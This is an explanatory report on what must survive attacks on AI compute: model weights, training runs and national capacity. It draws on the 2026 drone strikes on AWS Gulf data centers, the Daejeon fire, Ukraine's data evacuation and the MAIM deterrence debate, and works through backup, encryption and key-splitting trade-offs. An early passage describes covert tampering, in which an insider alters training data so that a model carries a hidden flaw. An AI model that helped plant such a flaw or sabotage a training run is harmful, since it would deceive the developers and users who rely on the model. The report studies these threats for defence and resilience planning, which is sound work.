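# What has to survive an attack on AI compute: model weights, training runs or national capacity

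## AI compute and the ways it can be attacked

AI compute is the stock of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, together with the power, cooling, networks and staff they need. Most of it sits in data centers that a fairly small number of technology companies own or rent. Governments and armies now rely on models that run there, and rival states worry about the models that companies may train there next, so strategists have begun to discuss data centers as targets. The discussion was hypothetical until March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. How much such an attack harms the victim depends on what the site was for and what exists elsewhere.

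### Clusters, weights and checkpoints

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. A training cluster is a large group of them working on one calculation. Several GPUs share a server, servers fill racks, and a very fast network connects the racks. The cluster also needs storage systems, ordinary processors that feed in data, pumps and chillers that carry off heat, and a substation whose transformers reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the servers can use. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, says the clusters that train AI models have over 100,000 GPUs and expects a single run to need up to a gigawatt, enough power for a city. A cluster needs all of these parts to work, so an attacker could stop it without touching a GPU, for example by disabling the cooling.

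An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In training, a cluster of chips takes a batch of examples, computes the model's predictions, measures how wrong they are, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes. It repeats this with batch after batch for weeks or months. Each chip handles only a share of the work and has to exchange results with the others before the next step can begin, so losing a small part of the cluster can stop the whole training run.

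Inference means running the finished model to get work out of it: answering a question, writing code, sorting intelligence reports. The weights no longer change. One group of chips can serve one user while another group, in another country, serves the next, and neither needs anything from the other. Inference therefore spreads over many sites far more easily than training does. (The line has blurred somewhat. Much current training has the model attempt tasks and then learn from the results, so a training run now contains a good deal of inference.)

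Model weights are files that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. If a fire destroys the data center, a drive stored elsewhere can preserve the result of months of work by 100,000 chips. Holding that much work in a file that is easy to copy also makes weights worth stealing, so developers limit where they keep copies.

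Resuming an interrupted training run requires the weights, the running averages that the training procedure keeps for every weight, and a record of which data has already been used. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all this, and is several times larger than the weights alone. If a missile destroys a cluster at noon and the newest checkpoint outside the building dates from six that morning, six hours of work are lost. Engineers call the age of the newest surviving copy the recovery point. The recovery time is how long it takes until the function works again, which is four months if the developer has to wait that long for a comparable cluster. Better backups shorten the recovery point but do almost nothing for the recovery time.

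### Kinds of attack, from the quietest to the most violent

An attack can destroy information (weights, checkpoints, data, code), work in progress (everything computed since the last good checkpoint) or equipment. Most attacks destroy more than one of these, in proportions that vary widely.

Covert tampering corrupts a model without damaging the equipment. An insider might alter the training data, or an intruder might change the code that updates the weights. The run continues without an alarm, but the model comes out worse than it should or with a hidden flaw. The developer still has its files, but they are wrong, and each new checkpoint preserves the damage. To recover, the developer has to find when the tampering happened and return to a checkpoint from before it, which may mean discarding weeks of work. Attackers may also get in through a component that was compromised before delivery.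 *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a US government effort to build superintelligence on existing supply chains could bring Chinese "trojan horses" into the data centers.

Cyber disruption is harder to miss. Attackers take down a network, interfere with the controllers that run cooling and power, or wipe storage. The victim usually loses the work done since the last checkpoint and then spends days or weeks on repairs. Overheating chips tend to shut themselves down before they burn, so most of the equipment should survive, although malicious control of pumps or switchgear can do lasting damage. Wiping storage is the more serious threat to information. If the backups are reachable from the same network as the originals, one intrusion can erase both. This is a common-cause loss, in which a single event destroys several copies or sites that looked independent.

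A limited strike is a single attack by missiles, drones or saboteurs that destroys one or a few sites. The main loss is equipment, and any training run on a destroyed site stops at once. Information is lost only if the site held the only copies, which the attacker may have no way to know. A sustained campaign repeats the attacks over weeks or months and also hits what the victim is rebuilding. Even if it destroys no more per day than a limited strike, the victim can no longer rely on repair, because each replacement site becomes a target and crews cannot work safely. A long campaign also gives the attacker time to find the backups.

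Attacks on chip factories or the power grid have the widest effects outside the AI industry. A strike on a chip factory would leave existing data centers running but reduce the supply of replacement and next-generation chips. Most AI chip fabrication and packaging takes place in Taiwan, as *America's Superintelligence Project* notes, and moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, so a strike on Taiwan's factories could hurt countries that nobody had attacked. An attack on the grid would idle chips without destroying them. Stored data would be safe, and training runs would have to restart from their last checkpoint. The attack could cut power to many data centers at once, along with hospitals and homes. The Washington Times (2026) relayed reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had threatened to hit Stargate, an AI data center in the Emirates, in retaliation if American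 forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

### Why analysts take such attacks seriously

One reason to attack a computing service is military, since an enemy gains by interrupting a service that armed forces depend on. Fortune (2026) reports the view of David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's long-range munitions, aircraft, space systems, missile defenses and drones. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that continuity of compute is already a national security priority, because federal agencies are embedding AI systems that act without human oversight or supply the main basis for decisions. Data centers can also be targets because of the payments they process. The Washington Times reports that an early strike in the Gulf war hit a data center that processed banking transactions, which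 its sources said were Iran's main way of paying the Revolutionary Guard.

These arguments are about inference and other running services. A separate argument concerns attacks on training, which aim to stop a model from coming into existence. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that alone had superintelligence might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it might endanger all of them. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to act before either happens. They also have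 the means, since large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Each state should therefore expect its own bid for dominance to fail, which should deter it from trying.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine, but MAIM threatens the AI project itself before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a country with retaliation after it attacks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalating series of measures a state could take against a rival's AI projects. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with weights, training data or chip production, or quietly degrade a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants, and then physical strikes on data centers, which they think states would probably not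 need. In the final stage, the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI. Their account is partly descriptive, since they claim that the AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Some readers also conclude that states should leave their AI projects vulnerable, which is a separate argument about policy.

It has gaps as a description. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence by attacking data centers or the energy infrastructure behind them, and separates its premises into claims that can be tested. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyse a similar situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think it is stable only while states can see and reach each other's projects. They believe both conditions probably hold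 now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that both could stop holding. They leave open how effective sabotage would be and whether it would provoke escalation, and they rate the risk of war in this situation as high.

A strike that destroys a cluster but leaves the weights and a recent checkpoint safe in another country only delays the target. Whether the threat of such a strike deters anyone depends on how long that delay would be.

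How far a government would go also seems to depend on what its officials believe about the technology. *Infinite Potential* describes crisis exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran for the research organisation RAND. The exercises concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks. Participants who thought AGI would reward whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed normal government processes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, would prefer the United States to prepare to withstand an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, they put the resilience of the AI ecosystem ahead of winning the race.

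This evidence does not show that a state would bomb a data center to prevent AGI. Iran struck Amazon's sites during a war that had other causes, and the remaining evidence consists of arguments and role-play.

### The CNAS report and its reception

This debate reached the newspapers in garbled form in late summer 2026. On 27 August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive. It follows both governments' choices through several phases, from a race that neither has won to a world where both have the technology. It also argues that the first state to reach AGI would not automatically dominate, since it would still have to turn the capability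 into wealth, power and influence.

One of the nine recommendations in the executive summary is to "conduct a scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary contains no call for strikes.

The body of the report includes force as one of several options. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, lead author Jacob Stokes writes of sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems" through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The "final option" is kinetic attack, "destroying things with missiles and bombs", which he describes as the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges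 US to prepare extreme measures* quotes another line, via the technology site Futurism: "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". As quoted, the wording about "the leading state" would cover an American lead as well as a Chinese one.

At an online event the following week, Stokes went a little further on preparation, saying that US agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Azernews misattributes this remark to the report.

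The headlines went further still. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, put strikes at the top of his Futurism article, though its one-line description mentions only preparing drills. TechRadar said the report suggests AGI is inevitable, which CNAS had expressly declined to judge. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, called the option a "proposal". In China, the Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers* treated the report as advocacy, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism", and dwelt on CNAS's closeness to official Washington. The editorial is decent evidence of how a threat to data centers sounds to the country that owns them, though poor evidence of what CNAS recommends.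 That reaction matters because deterrence, if it works, depends on how the other side understands the threat.

### What might have to survive

A defender can prepare for such attacks in roughly three ways. Hardening makes a site more difficult to destroy or disable, for example by burying it, defending it or giving it its own power. Dispersal spreads copies, work or chips across many sites so that no single loss is decisive. Rebuilding replaces what the attacker destroyed, drawing on spares, new production or compute diverted from other uses.

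Which defences are worth paying for depends on what has to survive the attack. It may be the weights of a finished model, which are files. It may be a training run in progress, which needs a recent checkpoint and a cluster large enough to continue. Or it may be national capacity, meaning all the training and inference compute a country can use, measured both on the day of the attack and over the following months.

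## The three goals, tested on real losses of data centers

An attack can end a training run but leave the model's weights intact, or leave both intact but make a country short of compute. Each goal therefore needs its own test of survival, one that gives a clear answer after a real disaster. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were one such disaster. A fire in South Korea and the evacuation of Ukraine's state data help separate the effects of the war in the Gulf from those of the sites' design.

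### What counts as survival

Weights survive if at least one intact, usable copy remains in the owner's hands. A partly damaged file is not intact. The developer can detect the damage by recomputing the file's checksum, a short number derived from its contents, and comparing it with the one on record. An encrypted copy is useless if the only key was in the building that burned. A copy that a foreign intelligence service stole may be intact, but the owner cannot use it. Survival is all or nothing for each model, because nine tenths of a weights file is normally useless.

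A training run survives if it can still finish within an acceptable delay. The owner has to say what is acceptable. A company that expects a rival's better model in the spring might give up on a run that slips by six weeks, while a government building a model for its own use might wait a year. The delay has three parts: the wait for another cluster, the repetition of lost work, and slower progress if the new cluster is smaller. Say the run had *W* days left, the attack erased *L* days of work, and the developer waits *T* days for a cluster that runs at a fraction *s* of the old speed. Then

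$$\text{delay} = T + \frac{W + L}{s} - W$$

Suppose an attack stops a 90-day training run on day 60, six hours after the last checkpoint. The developer waits 20 days for another cluster, which is half as fast. The run finishes about 50 days late: 20 days of waiting, half a day of repeated work and 30 extra days because the remaining work takes twice as long. Under a six-week limit on delay, the run has not survived, although the developer lost only six hours of computation.

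National capacity is measured over the months after an attack, as a share of what existed before it. The first day's figure alone can be badly misleading. If an attack halves one country's compute and the country recovers steadily to its old level over four months, it loses one month of its normal computing. A second country that loses only a fifth of its compute but replaces nothing for a year loses 2.4 months' worth.

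The total should include only compute that someone can use, so a warehouse full of GPUs without power counts as zero. Because the stock of AI chips is growing quickly, a country could pass its old level within a year and still be far behind where it would have been without the attack. A government can judge what it can do now by comparing its current compute with the stock it had before the attack, and can use the gap to the earlier forecast to estimate how much capacity the attack took away.

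### Surviving and being restored

Engineers set targets for both the recovery point and the recovery time. A bank might aim for a recovery point of one second, because each second of lost data would include payments, but accept a recovery time of an hour.

Recovery point and recovery time matter to different degrees for the three goals. A finished model no longer changes, so last year's copy is as good as yesterday's and the recovery point hardly matters. A training run changes every few seconds, so both measures matter. National capacity has no recovery point, because nobody can keep a backup copy of a chip or a power transformer, so only recovery time matters.

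Something survives if its owner never loses it, and is restored if the owner loses it and then gets it back. Strictly speaking, a developer cannot restore weights once every copy is gone. It can train a new model on the same data, perhaps an equally good one, but that model will have different weights and behave somewhat differently. Capacity can be restored even after it falls to zero. The distinction is useful when reading company statements after an attack, because "recovered" may mean that engineers found the data, that the service now runs in another country, or that the building works again.

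### Three cases where the goals come apart

If a country lost every large data center but had a copy of its best model on a drive in a bank vault, the weights would survive. One or two servers with eight high-end GPUs each have enough memory to load a model with a trillion weights, so if a university still had a few such machines, analysts at the defence ministry could be using the model within days. The country would avoid months of retraining, but it could give everyone else access only as fast as it found more chips.

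If an intruder instead wipes every copy of a developer's weights but leaves the clusters alone, national capacity is still 100 percent. If the data and code are safe, the developer can start training again immediately and will have a comparable model after roughly as many months as the original run took. Until then, it has to use an older model or someone else's.

In the last case, a developer has protected its training cluster well and its inference sites badly. A campaign destroys the inference sites in the second month of a training run, and the run finishes on schedule in the third. The developer then has a new model but almost nowhere to run it. This case separates the goals less cleanly than the other two, because a cluster that has finished training can switch to inference. The developer can then serve as many users as that one cluster allows, but this delays its next run. If it had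 planned to serve the model from ten clusters of that size, it can't serve nine tenths of the users. The goals separate completely only if the attackers also destroy the training cluster after the run ends.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computers in regions, each divided into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, far enough from the next zone that a fire or flood should not reach both. The region in the United Arab Emirates has three zones. Customers who need a service to keep running spread it over more than one zone, and some of Amazon's own services do this automatically.

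AWS (2026) reported on its public status page that "objects" struck a data center in one of the Emirati zones at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026 and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the building's power, including its generators. AWS expected to need several hours and advised customers to use the other two zones. A second zone failed shortly before ten the next morning. Judging by when AWS opened its notices, problems had begun about three minutes earlier at a zone in Bahrain, a separate AWS region. (Most accounts give a single date because it was still the evening of 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.) AWS did not name the cause until about 18 hours after the second Emirati zone failed. It then said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that another drone had hit close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

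The Iranian strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale), according to the Uptime Institute, a data center certifier cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the more sensitive government workloads are kept in US facilities, though some contractor data may have been affected. If he is right, the strikes mostly harmed banks, delivery companies and other private customers.

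#### Why the loss of a second zone was too much

Amazon's main storage service, S3, keeps customers' files across the zones of a region, and AWS designed it to withstand the total loss of one zone. S3 kept working normally for about 17 hours after the first zone went down. When the second zone failed, attempts to store or fetch files began to fail at high rates, and the console customers use to manage their machines stopped working properly.

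Many databases have a similar threshold. They accept changes only while a majority of their copies can reach one another. Otherwise, two groups of copies that had lost contact might each approve a different payment from the same account. If two of three copies are lost, the last cannot accept new records, even if it holds all the existing ones. MongoDB, a company that runs databases for its customers on Amazon's machines, kept a public incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). The log listed adding copies in another region as one option, which could give a database that has lost its majority enough copies to operate.

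Engineers design for the loss of only one zone because they expect zones to fail independently. Generators break and pipes burst at random, so two such accidents on the same day are very unlikely, but an enemy chooses its targets deliberately. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* explains that zones in one region typically lie within about 100 kilometres of each other. A force that can reach one can therefore probably reach them all. An attacker could treat the three zones as a single target, which makes this a common-cause loss.

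The two failures in the Emirates were 17 hours apart, long enough to move a good deal of data out of the country, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous. AWS at first pointed customers to the neighbouring zones and within two hours mentioned other regions as an alternative. Customers who followed the first advice may have moved into the zone that failed next.

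The surviving zones also had limited room. Less than five hours after the first strike, AWS warned of longer waits for new machines because so many customers were moving at once. After the second failure, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone, the only one still standing, kept working. This is a good reason to measure capacity by what people can use rather than by how many zones are still standing.

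#### Fire, water and racks

The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places firefighting caused water damage. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, relays details from an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. One facility took a direct hit and had significant structural damage. Fourteen racks of rented servers were out of service, five other racks were affected, water had come in and the cooling had failed. A second facility had an indirect hit and a small fire, whereas Amazon said publicly that both were directly struck.

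This is a second-hand account of what may have been an early inventory. If the count is roughly right, the drones disabled about nineteen racks at the worst-hit site, while a large data center holds thousands. Most of the lost computing would then have come from water and from damage to the building, power and cooling. An attacker can evidently stop a site without destroying most of its computers.

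#### What came back and what did not

Amazon's engineers tried to restore services by changing the software where they could not yet repair the buildings. By 3 March they had S3 storing and retrieving new files. Files from before the strikes were still hard to retrieve, and much of that data was unavailable. AWS said full access depended on restoring the damaged equipment.

AWS's estimates for a full recovery grew steadily worse, from several hours on 1 March to "at least a day" on 2 March. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* still reported the one-day estimate on 3 March, though AWS had by then also warned that recovery would be prolonged. On 30 April the company expected the work in the Emirates to take several months, and on 15 September it gave no date.

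The attacks in Bahrain continued. For most of March only one zone there was damaged, and AWS had begun to advise customers to leave. Centrum.cz reports further drone activity on 24 March and another fire around 1 April. According to MongoDB's log, the company was still telling customers on 26 March that they could extend the life of their backups in Bahrain. Six days later, it reported that databases in the region were not running, that customers could neither move them nor restore them from backups there, and that nothing could be done for data held only in Bahrain. AWS dates the loss of the second zone to April. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahraini data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed".

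On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to data held only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirati zone to be hit. It said it had exhausted every option for Bahrain. The damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand", according to an AWS notice quoted in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) calls this a permanent loss. AWS did not say whether the disks were destroyed or merely unreadable. The result is the same for a customer with no other copy, so the test for weights is whether the owner has a usable copy.

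Most customers had copies elsewhere or got their data out in time. In Bahrain they had about a month between the first damage and the end of service, and The Times of Israel reports that most moved in that time. The rest found that backups within a region can fail along with the originals. AWS offers storage in other parts of the world, but TeleGeography points out that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Some may also have hesitated for legal reasons, since AWS repeatedly reminded them to consider rules on where their data may be held.

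Recovery times varied just as widely. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to Centrum.cz. The region it left had still not recovered by mid-November 2026, more than eight months later. By then AWS had marked only five of the roughly 140 affected services in the Emirates as restored, and all five were worldwide services that do not depend on the region. MongoDB marked the incident "resolved" on 3 September to tidy up its status page, but explained in the same entry that the problem was ongoing.

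Several large banks in the Emirates also had outages in the first days. The National said it was unclear whether the damage at AWS was the cause, but Reuters later cited a person familiar with the matter who said the AWS outages had affected some banking operations. The AWS outages probably caused at least part of the disruption, though nobody has published a breakdown.

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had continued without broad stoppages, despite higher insurance costs, some delays and new Iranian threats against companies in the region. AWS plans to replace its equipment in the Emirates and to give an update on Bahrain in early 2027. The Emirates may also spread out a planned five-gigawatt AI campus and put parts of it underground.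 The country may well soon have more AI compute than before the war, even if Amazon's damaged zones never reopen. The loss may instead be capacity that never gets built. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the planned campus, but Tom's Hardware, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says that no lease had been signed by September, well over a year after the announcement. It is unclear how much of that hesitation is due to the drones.

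### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from its backup power supply. It burned for most of a day. The government first reported 647 systems offline, including postal banking and official identity services, and later corrected the total to 709. The fire destroyed 96 of them, and staff switched off the rest to protect them from heat and moisture after the cooling failed.

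One of the destroyed systems was G-Drive, a storage service where about 125,000 officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes, and the government kept the only copy in the same building as the service. Officials said the system was too large to back up. Some documents could be pieced together from a separate system for official records and from staff computers, but years of working files were lost, even though nobody had attacked the building.

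The interior ministry had nearly all the systems running again by mid-November, about seven weeks after the fire. It rebuilt some of the destroyed ones at another government center in Daegu. The Gulf sites were still offline after more than eight months, and physical damage seems to explain only part of the difference. In Daejeon, engineers could enter as soon as the building cooled, suppliers could deliver, and nobody attacked the replacement systems. In the Gulf, crews had to work during a war. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver, according to Centrum.cz, and customers and operators with sites elsewhere had little reason to return quickly.

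The two cases also differ in which goal failed. Most of the capacity in Daejeon survived the fire but was switched off, while the files on G-Drive were destroyed. Better protection for the servers would have shortened the outage, and a second copy in another city would have saved the files even if the building had collapsed.

### Ukraine moves its data abroad

Ukraine saved its state data before most of it was in danger. Ukrainian law required the government to keep certain data on servers inside the country until parliament lifted the restriction on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Within days Amazon was sending suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and Ukrainian officials filled them with registers of population, land ownership, tax and education. By June Amazon put the total at more than 10,000 terabytes. Microsoft moved other government systems to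 its data centers around Europe.

Microsoft reported in June 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data center, and that Russian hackers had tried to wipe government networks. Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud services, so they had a commercial interest in making this story sound good, but the basic facts are not in dispute. Ukraine's registers remained available through attacks that could have destroyed the originals.

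PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, also moved its running services. According to Amazon, the bank transferred 270 applications and four petabytes of customer data in less than 45 days. A backup drive can preserve account records, but customers can't pay by card unless computers are running to process the payments. PrivatBank used computers abroad for this, as Careem did four years later. A country's usable capacity can thus include machines abroad, as long as the host allows their use and the network connection works.

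A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which is one five-thousandth of the data Ukraine had moved by June and a tiny fraction of what burned in Daejeon, so size doesn't justify keeping only one copy. Secrecy is a stronger reason to keep only one, and it matters more to an AI developer than it did to the owners of land registers.

### How a frontier AI cluster differs

None of these events is publicly known to have interrupted a frontier training run. The Gulf strikes did disrupt some AI services in the Emirates, where AWS's list of affected services includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to ready-made AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own. But AWS has not said how many AI chips were in the damaged buildings, or whether the data it could not recover included any customer's model. The strikes are therefore strong evidence about losing files and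 general computing services, but almost no evidence about losing a training run.

Of these results, Careem's fast move applies least well to AI developers. Careem needed ordinary servers, and Amazon had spare ones in other regions. Amazon said that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. A developer that loses a cluster of 100,000 GPUs on one fast network needs a similar cluster to replace it, and few of those exist and even fewer are idle. The thousands of customers who left the Gulf could also each find capacity separately, but a training run can't be split up that way because its chips have to exchange results at every step.

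The threshold of two zones in three also doesn't carry over to training runs. Amazon's customers could survive the loss of one zone because their services already ran in another. A training run at a single site may stop with the first hit, and its owner then depends on checkpoints and on finding another cluster. A run across several sites would have some protection only if its software can continue after losing one.

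Eight months offline is also a poor estimate of how long a government would need to restore a cluster it considered vital. Amazon could wait for the war to end because it had other regions and paying customers had already moved. A government might rebuild under fire, take chips from less important users, or pay for equipment meant for someone else. But the largest AI sites depend on very large transformers and dense liquid cooling, which may be harder to replace than anything Amazon lost in the Gulf. The Gulf losses don't show which effect would be larger.

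The attackers' aims were different too. Iran was fighting a war and said it wanted to hit services that the US military used. Nobody in these cases was trying to stop a model from being finished, so nobody timed a strike for just before a checkpoint, looked for the one cluster that could not be replaced, or searched for hidden backups. An attacker with that aim would be more dangerous to a training run than a few drones were to Amazon's customers, and could achieve more with the same number of weapons.

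## Keeping a model's weights

Keeping a finished model is the cheapest of the three goals, because copying a file costs almost nothing. But each backup gives thieves another place to steal the model from, and a surviving copy is of little use without the machines, software and people to run it.

### How big the file is

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Mistral (2026), a French developer, gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the file is 2.1 terabytes. Developers often round the weights to 8 bits, which halves the file to about 1 terabyte and usually reduces quality only slightly. Rounding to 4 bits shrinks it to a little over half a terabyte, with a greater risk of reducing quality. Rounding can't be undone, so an archive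 should hold the most precise version, even if emergency copies are smaller.

A 10-gigabit-per-second network link carries 2.1 terabytes in 28 minutes. The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but even a model ten times as large as Mistral's would fit on a few hard drives.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that the size of weight files helps defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. If a site caps its outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, a thief needs almost two days to get 2.1 terabytes out. The cap hardly affects the owner, who can send a backup by courier.

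### How copies trade loss against theft

Suppose the owner keeps *n* copies at different sites. Over the course of a war, each site has a chance *p* of losing its copy, independently of the others, and there is a chance *b* of a common-cause loss that takes all the copies together. The chance of losing every copy is

$$b + (1-b)\,p^n$$

The second term covers the wars in which no common-cause loss happens but the sites fail one by one. With *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.02, an owner with four copies has a 2.8 percent chance of losing the model. Eight copies reduce this only to 2.0 percent, and no number of copies can bring it below *b*. (These inputs are illustrative. There have been too few attacks on AI developers to measure them.)

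Making the copies different from one another usually helps more than adding copies. If an intruder can reach all eight from one network, or the same faulty backup software wrote all eight, they may fail together, as backups within one cloud region did in the Gulf. The owner could keep one copy offline, one in another country and one with a separate organisation. If this halves *b* to 1 percent, the chance of losing all four copies falls to 1.8 percent, which is lower than any number of copies could achieve with *b* at 2 percent.

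The risk of theft rises with every copy, because a thief needs only one. If each site has a chance *q* of theft over the same period, the chance that someone steals at least one of the *n* copies is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses *q* = 0.02.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 7.8% |
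| 8 | 2.0% | 14.9% |

An owner who fears loss and theft equally should stop at three copies, since a fourth raises the risk of theft slightly more than it lowers the risk of loss. An owner who thinks theft is ten times as bad as loss should stop at two and accept an 11 percent chance of losing the model altogether. If thefts are not independent, the table somewhat overstates how much extra copies raise the risk of theft. For example, a thief with a senior administrator's password might be able to open every site.

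Developers worried about theft have been moving toward keeping fewer copies of their weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, and expected developers to confine them to data centers. This is a sensible defense against spies, but it also removes copies that could have served as backups, so developers should replace them with deliberate ones.

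### Encrypted copies and split keys

Encryption resolves most of this conflict for copies in storage. The owner encrypts the file with a secret key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and keeps the key somewhere else. A thief who takes the drive can't read the two terabytes on it without the key. The owner can then make many copies with little worry about theft, but has to protect the key. If the key is lost, every copy becomes useless, so careless encryption can increase the risk of common-cause loss.

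Giving the key to several people protects it against loss but brings back the problem of theft, since any one of them could betray it. A better method is to split the key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can restore it and fewer than *k* learn nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to do this in 1979. To require three holders, the owner picks two random numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and uses them with the key *s* to define a curve:

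$$f(x) = s + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$$

The first holder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out *f*(0), which is the key. Infinitely many such curves pass through two points, with every possible value at zero, so two holders can't narrow the key down. (In practice, computers do the sums with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true for numbers of limited size.)

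The choice of *k* and *n* matters a good deal. Suppose each holder has a 30 percent chance of being killed, cut off or otherwise unable to help, and a 2 percent chance of giving up their share to a thief.

| Who holds the key | Chance that the owner can't restore it | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 2% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.008% |
| Any 3 of 7 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 9 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

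An owner with eight encrypted copies and a key that any three of nine holders can restore has a 2.4 percent chance of losing the model. The chance that a thief gets both a copy and the key is about 0.01 percent. On these assumptions, this arrangement is safer than four unencrypted copies, which carry a 2.8 percent risk of loss and a 7.8 percent risk of theft. The advantage disappears if all nine holders work in the same headquarters or keep their shares of the key in the same password manager.

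Encryption protects a stored copy much better than one in use, because the chips have to work with the decrypted weights. Confidential computing narrows this gap by isolating the memory that holds them. In a reference design by the chipmaker NVIDIA, the model arrives at a customer's site fully encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware or software. This helps against theft, but it means the key service has to survive an attack too. If the service was in the data center that burned down, or doesn't approve the only machines left, the owner can't open even an intact copy. An emergency copy therefore needs a way to release its key without relying on the normal sites.

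The owner also has to know that a copy is still good. An intruder who can alter the weights can probably alter a checksum stored beside them, so the owner should keep the checksums elsewhere and sign them digitally. Checksums can't reveal tampering that happened before the copy was made, which is a reason to keep some older versions on storage that nobody can overwrite. The most convincing check is to load the copy on a separate machine once or twice a year, give it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

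### From locked-up weights to secure data centers

Most published work on protecting weights is about theft, and RAND's 2024 study shaped much of it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, sorted attackers into five classes by capability, and described five security levels to match. It focused on weights because they combine everything that went into a model, including training that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all that and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and enough chips for inference. RAND expressly left out protecting a model's integrity and availability, so the study is a good guide to the theft column of the first table but doesn't cover the loss column.

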